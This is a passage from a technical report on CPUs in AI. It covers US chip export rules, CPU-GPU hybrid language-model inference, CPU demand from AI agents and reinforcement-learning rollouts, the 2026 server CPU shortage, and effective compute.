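The current rules also depend less on a chip's name than the argument implies. The Commerce Department's latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it applies to chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the new rule targets this practice. Exporters now need a license to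 supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance."

This unit, like Epoch AI's measure of performance, is peak speed (here in TFLOP/s) times bits per number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. An LX2 scores about 7,700 with 8-bit numbers, about half the H100's score. A CPU with large matrix units can therefore score high, but the rule covers a chip only if it also meets the definitions in the control list.

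A Chinese company that wants a foreign factory to make its chips faces another obstacle, because the rules presume that certain logic chips made with advanced processes are controlled data-center chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November rule removes two ways for manufacturers to overcome this presumption when the designer is Chinese. CPUs are logic chips, so the presumption could apply to a chip like the LX2 if a Chinese company ordered it abroad.

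The stronger reply to the loophole argument is that CPUs add little AI capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer ending El Capitan's reign* calls LineShine "a genuine double-precision champion" but not a world-leading machine for AI training. China may be able to get as much capacity by buying GPUs. The US still bars NVIDIA from selling China its Blackwell chips, but President Trump announced in December 2025 that it could sell the H200, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic performance, and at the H100's 2024 price, 3,900 of them would cost about $110 million, less than 0.1% of what the world spent on AI chips in 2025.

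A chip like the LX2 also doesn't avoid the shortages that limit the supply of accelerators. LineShine contains about 1.45 petabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 18,000 H100s, but it trains only about as fast as 3,900 of them. A country short of this memory would get more AI training from it by using it in accelerators.

Chinese researchers already have accelerators to use. The team that modeled the forces between atoms also ran its software on a second Chinese supercomputer, with 45,056 GPU-type accelerators. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier satellite-image model that was trained on 512 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It has 14.7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as their own model.

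## Running language models on CPUs, alone and beside GPUs

CPUs are less far behind GPUs at running a language model for one user than at training one. Training is limited by arithmetic, which an H100 does about 20 times as fast as Intel's Granite Rapids. Decoding for a single user is limited by how fast the chip reads memory, and an H100 does this about seven times as fast as a good CPU server. The most useful programs for running language models on CPUs combine the CPU's large, cheap memory with the computing power of one or two GPUs.

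### The speed limit for one user

To write a token, a processor has to read every active weight from memory once. This sets an upper limit on the speed of decode:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights read per token

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a processor has to read all of it to generate each token. Current AMD and Intel servers read about 500 gigabytes per second from memory, according to *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025), so they can generate at most 62 tokens per second. An H100 can generate at most 419. People read about five words per second, so either is fast enough for a chat.

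In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count toward the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. At 4 bits each, those 37 billion take up 18.5 gigabytes, so the same server could write about 27 tokens per second. The whole model takes up about 336 gigabytes, which fits in one server's ordinary memory but would fill the memory of more than four H100s.

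The limit depends on memory bandwidth, whatever the processor. Microsoft's HBv5 cloud servers, whose CPUs have high-bandwidth memory, reach 7 terabytes per second. In principle, they could run the 8-billion-parameter model at 875 tokens per second, twice the H100's limit.

Large batches restore the GPU's lead, because a processor reads each weight once for all users but has to do the arithmetic for each of them. The table shows the limits for the 8-billion-parameter model on the 500 GB/s server and on an H100, leaving out the key-value cache. It assumes that the server reaches the 40 TFLOP/s measured on Granite Rapids and that the H100 runs at 80% of its 16-bit peak.

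| Users at once | CPU server, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second | H100's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 419 | 7 times |
| 40 | 2,500 | 17,000 | 7 times |
| 150 | 2,500 | 49,000 | 20 times |

The CPU reaches its arithmetic limit at about 40 users, and the H100 at about 120. Real servers do worse. Lenovo reports that two Intel Xeon 6787P processors running Llama 3.1 8B reached 776 tokens per second in MLPerf 6.0, an industry benchmark, when all the requests were available from the start. They reached 282 when requests arrived over time and the delay was limited. Unlike the table, the benchmark includes reading the prompts.

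### Fewer bits per weight

The simplest way to raise the limit is quantization, storing each weight in fewer bits. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a 32-core Xeon, going from 16 bits to 8 cut the time per token for one user almost in half, as the formula predicts. With larger batches, total output hardly changed.

Many recent models come in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that GPUs can multiply directly but current server CPUs can't. Programs usually convert the weights to 16 bits first, which doubles the memory the weights need and cancels the speed gained from the shorter format. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes vector code that works from the 8-bit weights instead. A typical multiplication took 15.5 microseconds, compared with 69.5 using AMD's library at 16 bits.

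### Experts in CPU memory

A mixture-of-experts model divides naturally between a CPU and a GPU. Every token uses the attention layers and a few shared parts of the model, so these belong in the GPU's small, fast memory. The rest of the model, which is nearly all of it, consists of experts. Each token uses only a few of these, so they can stay in the CPU's ordinary memory.

KTransformers, a program from Tsinghua University and the company Approaching.AI, splits a model between the GPU and the CPU. With DeepSeek-V3, it puts 17 billion parameters on the GPU and 654 billion on the CPU side. In each of 58 layers, the model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token. The CPU runs those 8 and sends only the results to the GPU.

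Sending the experts themselves to the GPU would be much slower. The experts chosen for each token contain about 20 billion parameters, or 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The PCIe 4.0 link between the CPU and the GPU carries at most 32 gigabytes per second, so the transfer alone would take about a third of a second per token. Two Xeons can read the same data from their own memory in about 23 milliseconds.

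Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the KTransformers program on a server with two 36-core Xeons and either an A100 or an RTX 4080, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. They ran three mixture-of-experts models for one user at a time. KTransformers was 1.25 to 4.09 times as fast at decode as two earlier programs, Fiddler and llama.cpp, and 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast at prefill.

Much of the gain came from removing waste. Fiddler sent the GPU more than 7,000 separate commands for each token, and issuing them took 73% of the GPU's running time. KTransformers records the sequence once and replays it as a single command. Its AMX code reached 21.3 TFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3's experts, compared with 5.4 TFLOP/s for PyTorch, which also used AMX. KTransformers uses AMX only for prefill because ordinary vector instructions were faster in decode.

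The CPU and GPU still spent much of their time waiting for each other, since each layer needs the results of the one before. Chen, Xie and colleagues reduced this waiting by changing the model slightly. The CPU finishes some of the experts while the GPU works on the next layer's attention, and the program adds their results one layer later than in the original design. Delaying three of the eight experts kept the CPU busy all the time and raised decode speed by 33%. In a 4-bit version, delaying six experts lowered average scores on a set of varied tests by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when those six were skipped altogether.

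Wang and colleagues, also at Tsinghua, built a faster system on a machine with two low-end AMD server processors, 1.15 terabytes of memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. It ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, at 21.5 tokens per second in its original 8-bit form and at 28 in a 4-bit version. KTransformers ran the 4-bit version at 22 tokens per second on the same machine.

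The 4-bit version was only 1.3 times as fast, as Amdahl's law explains. It takes up 404 gigabytes, about 60% of the original, because some weights keep more than 4 bits. Wang and colleagues found that the CPU's work on experts takes about 60% of decode time. If that work takes 60% as long and the rest stays the same, the speedup is 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), or about 1.3. The machine also ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 at 22.4 tokens per second. Kimi K2 was no slower than the smaller DeepSeek-R1 because it uses fewer parameters per token.

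Serving several users at once raises the total speed of a mixture-of-experts model much less than that of a dense model, because each user's token needs different experts. If two tokens each picked 8 of 256 experts independently, they would share an expert once every four layers on average, so the CPU would have to read nearly 16 experts per layer instead of 8. With six users, it would have to read about 44. In Wang and colleagues' tests, six users together got only 1.6 times as many tokens per second as one user alone, or about 6 tokens per second each. Data centers avoid this problem by processing thousands of tokens at a time.

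Long prompts are also hard for the CPU, because prefill speed depends on arithmetic. KTransformers with AMX takes about 20 seconds to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues estimate about 100 seconds for 32,000. They moved this work back to the GPU, using a program that streams the experts over the PCIe link while the GPU calculates with those that have already arrived. This would be impractical for one token, but with thousands of tokens each weight is used in enough calculations to justify the transfer time. One RTX 5090 read up to 1,200 tokens per second and finished a 32,000-token prompt within 30 seconds. The CPU was the better choice for prompts below about 4,000 tokens.

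Other programs make this choice separately for each expert. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes Apex, which builds on KTransformers. Apex decides where to run each expert based on how many tokens are waiting for it and the measured speeds of the CPU, the GPU and the link between them. *HiNa-MoE* (2026) explains that KTransformers arranges weights in memory to suit AMX, and standard GPU software can't read that arrangement, so a program that moves experts between the CPU and the GPU has to convert the weights or keep a second copy.

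The main attraction of all these systems is cheap memory. Wang and colleagues put ordinary memory at about $3 per gigabyte and high-bandwidth memory at about $30, so holding DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits takes about $2,000 of ordinary memory or $20,000 of high-bandwidth memory. In practice nobody buys high-bandwidth memory by itself, and the nine H100s needed to hold the model would cost about $250,000. That cluster could serve far more people than a CPU system, but a hospital or laboratory that wants to keep its data in-house may have only a few users at a time.

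Laptops and desktops gain less, because their processors mostly lack AMX and have slower memory. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that selects which matrices to keep on the GPU, and revises the selection when another program slows the CPU or the laptop overheats. It decoded up to 3.3 times as fast as llama.cpp with the same amount of GPU memory.

### Attention and whole requests

In a data center, the GPUs usually have enough memory for the model but not for all the users' key-value caches. A server's CPUs often have several times as much memory as its GPUs, so programs can store some of the caches there. Sending those caches back to the GPU for every token would overload the link between them. It is better for the CPU to do the attention calculation on the caches it stores, so that the two processors exchange only the data for the newest token.

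Attention suits a CPU because it does little arithmetic per byte of data. Lin and colleagues found that their 12-core Xeon ran attention about as fast as an RTX 4090 for one request, but up to about ten times slower for more requests. AMX reduces the CPU's lag on the model's large matrix multiplications from nearly 100-fold to about tenfold, so a CPU with AMX can take on more than attention.

*LIA* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses AMX to run parts of a model on the CPU when the model is too large for one GPU. The paper paired an H100 with a Xeon and compared LIA with the latest program that kept weights in CPU memory for a single GPU. With a Sapphire Rapids Xeon, LIA answered up to 5 times as fast and had up to 3.7 times the throughput. With the newer Granite Rapids, it answered up to 19 times as fast and had up to 5.1 times the throughput. Both systems had too little GPU memory to hold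 the model, so the results apply to operators limited to one H100. An operator with enough GPUs to hold the model would gain much less.

*NEO* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved only part of the attention work and the caches to the CPU, so the GPU could serve larger batches. But NEO lets the CPU work on a request only when the GPU has enough other work to cover the delay. Lin and colleagues found that requests on the CPU side sometimes stalled for seconds at a time.

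The program DualPace (October 2026) gives the CPU its own queue. The GPU processes every prompt. If the resulting cache doesn't fit in GPU memory, the program copies it to CPU memory, and the CPU generates the answer at its own pace. On the machine with the RTX 4090, the CPU generates answers alone for batches of up to 16 requests. For batches of 17 to 32, it sends the model's final step to the GPU. For larger batches, it also sends the multiplications that follow attention in each layer.

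Lin and colleagues compared DualPace with NEO and with vLLM, a popular serving program that used only the GPU in this test. They replayed 2,000 real conversation requests from Microsoft's cloud and measured how many requests per second each program could handle while keeping the average time per output token, including any wait, to one second.

| Model | GPUs | CPU cores | Gain over NEO | Gain over vLLM |
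|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One RTX 4090 | 12 | 43% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | Two H20s | 24 | 7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | Four H20s | 48 | 18% | 24% |

The gain was largest on the gaming card, which has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which leaves room for about 15 conversations of 4,000 tokens. Another 120 gigabytes of CPU memory can hold more than 200 such conversations. Doubling the CPU memory to 240 gigabytes did not increase throughput further, because the CPU could not process requests any faster. The results for the H20, a data-center GPU, are a better guide to what a cloud provider could expect.

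DualPace also has drawbacks. Tokens arrived more evenly with vLLM, since a request that stays on the GPU never waits for the slower CPU. Lin and colleagues also tried requests for computer code, which had long prompts and answers averaging only 22 tokens. Nearly all of that work is prefill, which DualPace leaves to the GPU, and the GPU alone did better for both Qwen models.

### Matrix units and ordinary cores together

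Phones and laptops have a smaller version of the same scheduling problem. Apple's M4 Pro has two shared matrix units of Arm's SME design alongside its ordinary cores, and a program can use either or both. Chen and Chen (2026), in *SMEPilot*, measured 1.85 TFLOP/s on eight cores, 2.92 on the two matrix units and 4.27 on all of them together. But the cores alone could read 247 gigabytes per second from memory, and adding the matrix units didn't raise that.

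The roofline rule turns these measurements into a plan for each step of the model:

| Operations per byte | What limits the speed | Best place to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 7.5 | Memory | Ordinary cores |
| About 7.5 to 12 | Arithmetic on the cores, memory on the matrix units | Matrix units |
| Above about 12 | Arithmetic on both | Both together |

Decode for one user falls in the top row, decode for a batch often falls in the middle row, and prefill falls in the bottom row. Attention alternates between matrix multiplications and steps such as exponentials, which take four times as long on the M4 Pro's matrix units as on its cores. SMEPilot splits attention into blocks so the matrix units can multiply one block while the cores finish another.

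Chen and Chen (June 2026) tested the program on the M4 Pro, a MediaTek phone chip and a Huawei server processor. They ran Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, though not every model on every chip. They compared the program with the standard CPU version of llama.cpp.

- With prompts of several thousand tokens and very short answers, SMEPilot was 1.13 to 3.56 times as fast.
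- On short math questions, it was 1.0 to 3.94 times as fast. The gain was close to zero for one or two users and grew with the batch.
- On answers averaging more than 5,000 tokens, it was 1.0 to 2.95 times as fast.

Only part of this speedup comes from the division of work. In the large multiplications of prefill, SMEPilot was 6 to 7 times as fast as llama.cpp's CPU code but only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as Apple's library, which already uses the matrix units. In a test with Qwen3-4B, SMEPilot used about half as much energy as llama.cpp, mainly because it finished sooner.

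On Llama 3.2 3B, SMEPilot reached 72 to 96% of the speed of the M4 Pro's built-in GPU. The gap is small partly because the CPU and GPU in Apple's chips share the same memory. An application could therefore run a small model on the CPU while a game or video editor uses the GPU, with little loss of speed.

### Cost per token

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the cost per million tokens of running Llama 2 7B on a 60-core Xeon CPU and an H100 GPU, based on cloud rental prices. Both chips ran in a secure mode that slowed them by only a few percent. For one user with a short prompt, the H100 cost up to twice as much per token. This gap shrank as the batch grew and disappeared at a batch size of 128. Longer prompts had an even stronger effect. At a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

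The 2025 comparison, for which Intel supplied hardware and funding, favors the CPU. A 7-billion-parameter model uses a small part of an H100, but a customer who wants a confidential H100 has to rent the whole GPU, while CPU capacity can be rented in amounts as small as 16 cores. For the CPU, Chrapek and colleagues also used spot prices, the discounted rates cloud companies charge for spare machines.

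At purchase prices, however, an H100 offers about four times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the 60-core Xeon, even before counting the cost of the CPU's memory. The H100 costs about 2.6 times as much and reads memory about 11 times as fast. This makes Wang and colleagues' choice of low-end processors sensible, since decode needs a server's memory channels much more than its cores, and cheaper processors can have just as many channels.

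Neither calculation favors CPUs for large-scale serving. Providers serve as many users as they can on each GPU, and the H100 had already caught up with the CPU at a batch size of 128 on a small model with short prompts. The providers' newest GPUs also cost far less per token than the H100 generation.

CPUs already installed beside GPUs can add some capacity, but not much in a large server. Eight H100s can read 26.8 terabytes per second from their memory. Two CPUs like those in Wang and colleagues' machine would add at most 1.2 terabytes per second, or about 5%. Two Granite Rapids processors would add about 1% to the server's arithmetic capacity. The CPUs' extra memory can help more than these percentages suggest when the GPUs have run out of room for caches, as DualPace's results show. But a provider whose workload is long prompts and short answers would gain almost nothing.

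## AI agents and reinforcement learning: the work that falls to CPUs

CPUs in an AI data center mainly keep the GPUs supplied with work and run the programs that AI agents use. Running the model is a small part of what CPUs do. Agents have greatly increased the work of running programs. Developers also train models by having them attempt agents' tasks, so CPUs now run code during training as well. In 2026 this demand helped cause a shortage of server CPUs.

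### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a calendar program. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine where it can edit files and run commands without damaging anything else. It works in rounds:

| Step in one round | Processor |
|---|---|
| Convert the conversation so far into tokens | CPU |
| Read the tokens added since the last round (prefill) | GPU |
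| Write the next command, such as one that runs the tests (decode) | GPU, with a CPU starting each step |
| Run the command in the sandbox | CPU |
| Add the output to the conversation and begin the next round | CPU |

The agent stops when the model decides that the bug is fixed. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 7 to 37 rounds per task on three coding benchmarks. Listing files takes almost no time, but compiling a large program and running its tests can take minutes and a lot of memory. The typical sandbox in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, but one reached 28.

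*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the GPU's steps depend on a CPU. In a long session, the GPU can reuse more than 95% of each round's input from the key-value cache, but ordinary serving programs still convert the whole conversation into tokens again on the CPU every round. With long conversations and large batches, this conversion took up to about 80% of the wait for the first new token. A CPU also has to launch the GPU's calculations for every token of output. When a model runs across several GPUs, one late launch delays all of them.

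Chung and colleagues tested servers with four or eight GPUs. When a server had only one more CPU core than GPUs, requests often timed out after 200 seconds. For requests that didn't time out, giving the server plenty of cores while keeping the same GPUs cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.5 to 7.

### How much of the time goes to tools

The most detailed comparison of tool time and model time is *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), from Georgia Tech and Intel. The researchers ran five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel Granite Rapids CPU and an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU. The other had NVIDIA's 72-core Grace CPU and an H200, a GPU that runs language models faster than the RTX Pro 6000. The table gives the share of each task's total time spent on the main tool.

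| Agent and its main tool | With the RTX Pro 6000 | With the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions: searching 115 GB of text | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Chemistry, heavy molecules: generating 3D structures | 85% | 88% |
| Web questions: summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Software: running code | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Math questions: an online calculator | about 12% | about 23% |

(For the math agent, the figures cover everything except the model.)

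The share of time the software agent spent on tools rose because the H200 ran the model faster. If code execution takes 38% of the time and the model becomes three times as fast, code execution's share rises to 65%. Raj and colleagues also measured a similar speedup, with the H200 running the software agent's model 2.8 times as fast when 128 tasks ran at once. The two machines also had different CPUs, though, so the GPU may not explain the whole change.

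Amdahl's law shows what these shares mean for someone waiting for one task to finish:

| Share of time spent on tools | Speedup if tools run twice as fast | Speedup with an infinitely fast GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 times | 4.0 times |
| 38% | 1.23 times | 2.6 times |
| 65% | 1.48 times | 1.54 times |
| 89% | 1.80 times | 1.12 times |

At 65%, doubling the speed of the tools would help almost as much as an infinitely fast GPU.

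Two of the five people who wrote the study work at Intel, which sells CPUs. The study also used models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models take longer to write each command, so tools take up a smaller share of the time. But studies with stronger models also found that tools took a large share. Choi and colleagues, from Korea University and Microsoft, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that tools took 39% of the time on coding tasks. Chang and colleagues tested ten applications, most of them with large models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In five of them, tools and other work outside the language model took about as long as the model or longer. This work took over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer and 90% for one that runs machine learning experiments.

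Only part of the time agents spend using tools is CPU time. The machine learning agent's sandboxes contained GPUs, so most of its experiments probably ran on those. Web search depends largely on other companies' servers. In Choi and colleagues' tests, web requests took 49% of a search agent's time, while work on the local machine took 10.5%.

### Faster cores, more cores and better scheduling

Doubling a CPU's clock speed, the number of steps a core takes per second, doesn't necessarily make an agent's tools run twice as fast. Adiletta, Ji and colleagues at Brown University measured the effect of clock speed in November 2026 in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They recorded a model's answers on 39 command-line tasks and replayed them on an Intel desktop processor, so that every run used the same commands. They then subtracted the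 time a GPU would have taken.

Raising the clock from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, a factor of 2.2, made the median task only 1.154 times as fast for a single agent. (Adiletta and colleagues list medians of 12.05 and 10.28 seconds for runs with one thread per core, which give a ratio of 1.17.) With eight agents on eight cores, the speedup was 1.341.

By Amdahl's law, these results imply that only about a quarter of the CPU-side time depended on clock speed with one agent, and a little under half with eight. Slow memory doesn't seem to explain the rest, because doubling the memory's speed changed the median by about 1% or less. Much of the remaining time was probably spent waiting for other things, such as downloads or the disk, which a faster clock doesn't speed up.

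Based on these figures, a faster CPU would help much less in the 65% case. If the 2.2-fold increase in clock speed made all the tool work 2.2 times as fast, the whole task would speed up by 55%. With the single-agent result, it speeds up by about 9%, and with the eight-agent result, by about 20%. These estimates are rough because they combine two studies with different tasks and machines. Server chips also have little room for higher clocks. Adiletta and colleagues note that a 64-core Intel server chip of a related design reaches at most 3.9 gigahertz.

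Extra cores barely speed up a single agent, because it mostly runs one command after another. Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster. But data centers run thousands of agents, and each added core can serve another one. In the Brown tests, one agent on one core took an average of 25.4 seconds of CPU-side time per task. With eight agents on eight cores, the average rose to 29.0 seconds, but the eight together did about seven times as much work as one.

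Faster GPUs increase the number of CPU cores a data center needs. Suppose every task includes 65 seconds of running tools on one core. If the GPUs can handle the model's part of one task per second, 65 cores are busy at any moment. GPUs that are twice as fast can handle two tasks per second, but only if the data center has 130 cores to run the tools. With only 65 cores, half of the faster GPUs' capacity would sit idle.

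Choi and colleagues observed this effect on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects. They sent in one task every two seconds and gave the sandboxes a total of either two or eight cores. When the model answered at its normal speed, tasks ran 1.88 times as fast with eight cores as with two. When they made the model's answers take three times as long, the speedup was only 1.09 times, because fewer agents needed the CPU at the same moment.

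How much hardware an agent needs depends heavily on the task. Going from two cores to eight made answers 13 times as fast for an agent that searches a large collection of documents, but made almost no difference for a web search agent. On BigCodeBench, another coding benchmark, the main bottleneck was the disk, which was writing at close to its maximum speed even at the lowest request rate.

Better scheduling can bring gains of similar size without new hardware. When too many programs share a CPU, the operating system wastes time switching between them. Raj and colleagues limited a web question agent on the 72-core machine to 64 requests at a time instead of 256. At a high request rate, the agent completed 1.7 times as many requests per second. Choi and colleagues limited the number of tools running at once to the number of cores, which made the document search agent 3.2 times as fast on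 average.

The same limit made the SWE-bench agent 2.8 times slower. A likely reason is that some of its commands spend much of their time waiting for the disk, so their cores are idle while other commands queue. A scheduler therefore has to account for the kind of work each agent does.

### Running code during training

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve language models after the initial training on text. The model attempts a task many times, and the training software scores each attempt, called a rollout, then adjusts the model's weights to make the more successful actions more likely. Scoring a math answer may only require comparing it with the correct one, but each rollout of a coding task needs its own sandbox, dozens of commands and a run of the test suite. The training software can't use a rollout until the CPUs have finished this work, so a shortage of CPUs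 can slow down training.

*ProRL Agent* (2026) divides a rollout into three stages that depend on different hardware. Starting a sandbox uses disk and network capacity, the agent's rounds mostly need GPUs, and scoring can be nearly instant or require several minutes of tests. Rollouts take up most of the training time. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the share at over 70%, even on two simple game-like tasks.

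*ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of the CPUs' part. The researchers work at Peking University and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which used their system to train its MiMo models. In a coding workload, running commands and scoring the result took 47% of the average rollout's duration. The GPUs could work on other rollouts during that time, so they weren't necessarily idle.

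Xiaomi's setup had 3,840 CPU cores alongside a cluster of up to 384 GPUs. Each rollout usually reserves some CPU capacity from beginning to end but needs it less than half the time. Xiao and colleagues instead assigned cores only while a command was running and gave long test suites up to 32 cores each. On the same hardware, this made the average wait for CPU work 4.3 times shorter and each training step 1.4 times as fast.

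By Amdahl's law, if making the CPU work 4.3 times as fast made training 1.4 times as fast overall, the CPU work had been holding up training for roughly 37% of the time. Much of that time was spent waiting in a queue, so the share would be lower in a cluster that already had more cores or a better scheduler.

Running many rollouts at once keeps the GPUs busier. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a system with at least twice as many workers running agents as preparing sandboxes, so that some agents can use the GPU while others wait for a tool. But common training software still reserves a place on the GPU for a rollout while its command runs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on a coding workload in *VenusRL*. Each group of GPUs had room for 64 rollouts at once, but on average only about 49 were generating text.

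For VenusRL's developers, memory was a tighter limit than CPU speed. Sandboxes that share a core run more slowly, but a server that runs out of memory can't start another sandbox. Operators therefore reserve as much memory as each sandbox might need. On one of the company's servers, the sandboxes used about 8% of the memory on average. Sandboxes accounted for more than 60% of the project's costs other than GPUs. VenusRL cut the cost of running them by up to 89% compared with E2B, a widely used sandbox service, by packing them according to actual use and storing identical data only once.

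Starting and operating the sandboxes takes time too. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same 150 actions in four kinds of sandbox, leaving out the model and the scoring. A rollout took 23.4 seconds in the fastest kind and 42.5 in the slowest. With 1,000 sandboxes running at once, a million rollouts would take about 6.5 hours in the fastest kind and 11.8 in the slowest. All five researchers work at Daytona, which sells sandboxes and so benefits if developers take such delays seriously.

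### The server CPU shortage of 2026

Before 2026, a company could usually get server CPUs within one or two weeks. In February, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned Chinese customers of long delays, according to Macao News' *Chinese buyers struggle with long waits for CPUs as demand outstrips supply*. Intel said its inventory would be lowest in the first quarter and supply would improve from the second, according to PC Gamer's *Both Intel and AMD have warned Chinese customers of delays*.

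But the shortage spread, and in the spring computer makers such as Dell and HP complained of worsening delays, according to Sims's *It's not just memory anymore*. Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026) reported that by May Intel had raised prices twice and was moving production from PC chips to server chips. In July, James's *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (2026) described agreements that guaranteed buyers a supply for about a year, sometimes two or more, without fixing the price. Buyers used to make such commitments only for the scarcest components, as Hsiao points out in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (2026).

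| Date of report | Waiting time | Price increase |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, China | Intel: up to 6 months; AMD: 8–10 weeks | Over 10% for some Intel chips |
| Spring 2026 | Several months, up from two weeks | 10–15% expected |
| May 2026 | Intel: up to 6 months; AMD: 8–12 weeks | Up to 20% since March |
| July 2026, China | Not given | Over 40% |

Agents were only one cause of the CPU shortage. Stokel-Walker (2026) emphasizes them in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, and they do need far more CPU time than chatbots. But Reuters also listed Intel's manufacturing problems, a shortage of memory chips, and TSMC prioritizing AI chips. TSMC makes AMD's CPUs, so they compete with AI chips for space in the same factories.

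For AI companies, the delays probably matter more than the prices. Xiaomi's cluster had ten separate CPU cores per GPU when all 384 GPUs were in use. At the list price of Intel's 60-core Emerald Rapids, ten cores cost about $1,800, and a 40% increase would raise that to $2,500. The H100 they support cost about $28,000 in 2024, so even at the higher price the cores would add less than 10% to the cost of the GPU. But a company that has to wait months for CPUs can't run agents at full capacity on its GPUs.

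### New chips and the forecast of one CPU per GPU

Other companies have entered the market. On March 24, 2026, Arm announced the AGI CPU, its first chip of its own after 35 years of designing processors for others to make. Despite its name, which borrows the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, it is an ordinary server processor with 136 cores. Arm developed it with Meta. Tech Times reports that OpenAI and Cloudflare are also early partners and that Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, put demand at over $20 billion, twice what the company had planned to supply. NVIDIA has Vera, an 88-core successor to the Grace CPU that Raj and colleagues tested.

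Arm's AGI CPU has many cores but leaves out simultaneous multithreading, a feature that lets one core run two threads at once. The Brown results don't settle whether that choice is better for agents. Multithreading made the median task about 10% slower with four agents on four cores, but about 4% faster with eight agents on eight cores. The chip does little to relieve the manufacturing bottleneck, because TSMC makes it too, and Arm says the supply of silicon wafers limits its sales.

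Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has made the boldest forecast of CPU demand. On an earnings call in April 2026, he said that data centers had gone from about one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading toward one for one. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also said that AI was raising demand for CPUs. Both companies sell CPUs, and both executives were speaking to investors, so neither is a neutral source.

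The ratio of CPUs to GPUs is also a poor measure of computing capacity, because one CPU may have several times as many cores as another. One of the servers that Chung and colleagues tested has two 32-core CPUs and eight GPUs, which is one CPU for every four GPUs but only eight CPU cores per GPU. NVIDIA's main Rubin system has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 GPUs, which is one CPU for every two GPUs and 44 cores per GPU. Pairing each GPU with one of Arm's chips would provide 136 cores per GPU, more than 13 times as many as Xiaomi's separate CPU cluster provides.

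Faster GPUs could close much of that gap. By Epoch AI's index, a GB300 can serve as many agents as eight H200s. Xiaomi's GPUs belong to the same generation as the H200, so a GB300 doing similar work might need about 80 cores. The next GPU, the VR200, would raise that to about 176, somewhat more than one of Arm's chips provides.

This estimate is probably too high, because the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in Epoch AI's own test, and better scheduling reduces the number of cores each agent needs. Halving the estimate gives about 40 cores per GB300 GPU and 90 per VR200 GPU, and 90 cores is roughly one Vera CPU. Tan's forecast is therefore plausible for data centers that mostly run or train coding agents, but much less plausible for those that mainly train models on text or run chatbots, which have few programs for the extra CPUs to run.

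## How much of recent AI progress came from hardware

Better chips account for about a fifth of the growth in the computation used to train frontier models, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Developers have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, and when that gain is included, the chips' share of overall progress falls to about a tenth. Both shares are uncertain estimates, and some of the progress usually attributed to better methods depended on having more hardware.

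### Effective compute

Researchers combine computation and methods in a single quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 at some reference date. If developers later reach the same capability with a third of the operations, efficiency rises to 3, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵. "Algorithms" here means nearly everything except computation, including network design, training recipes and better data.

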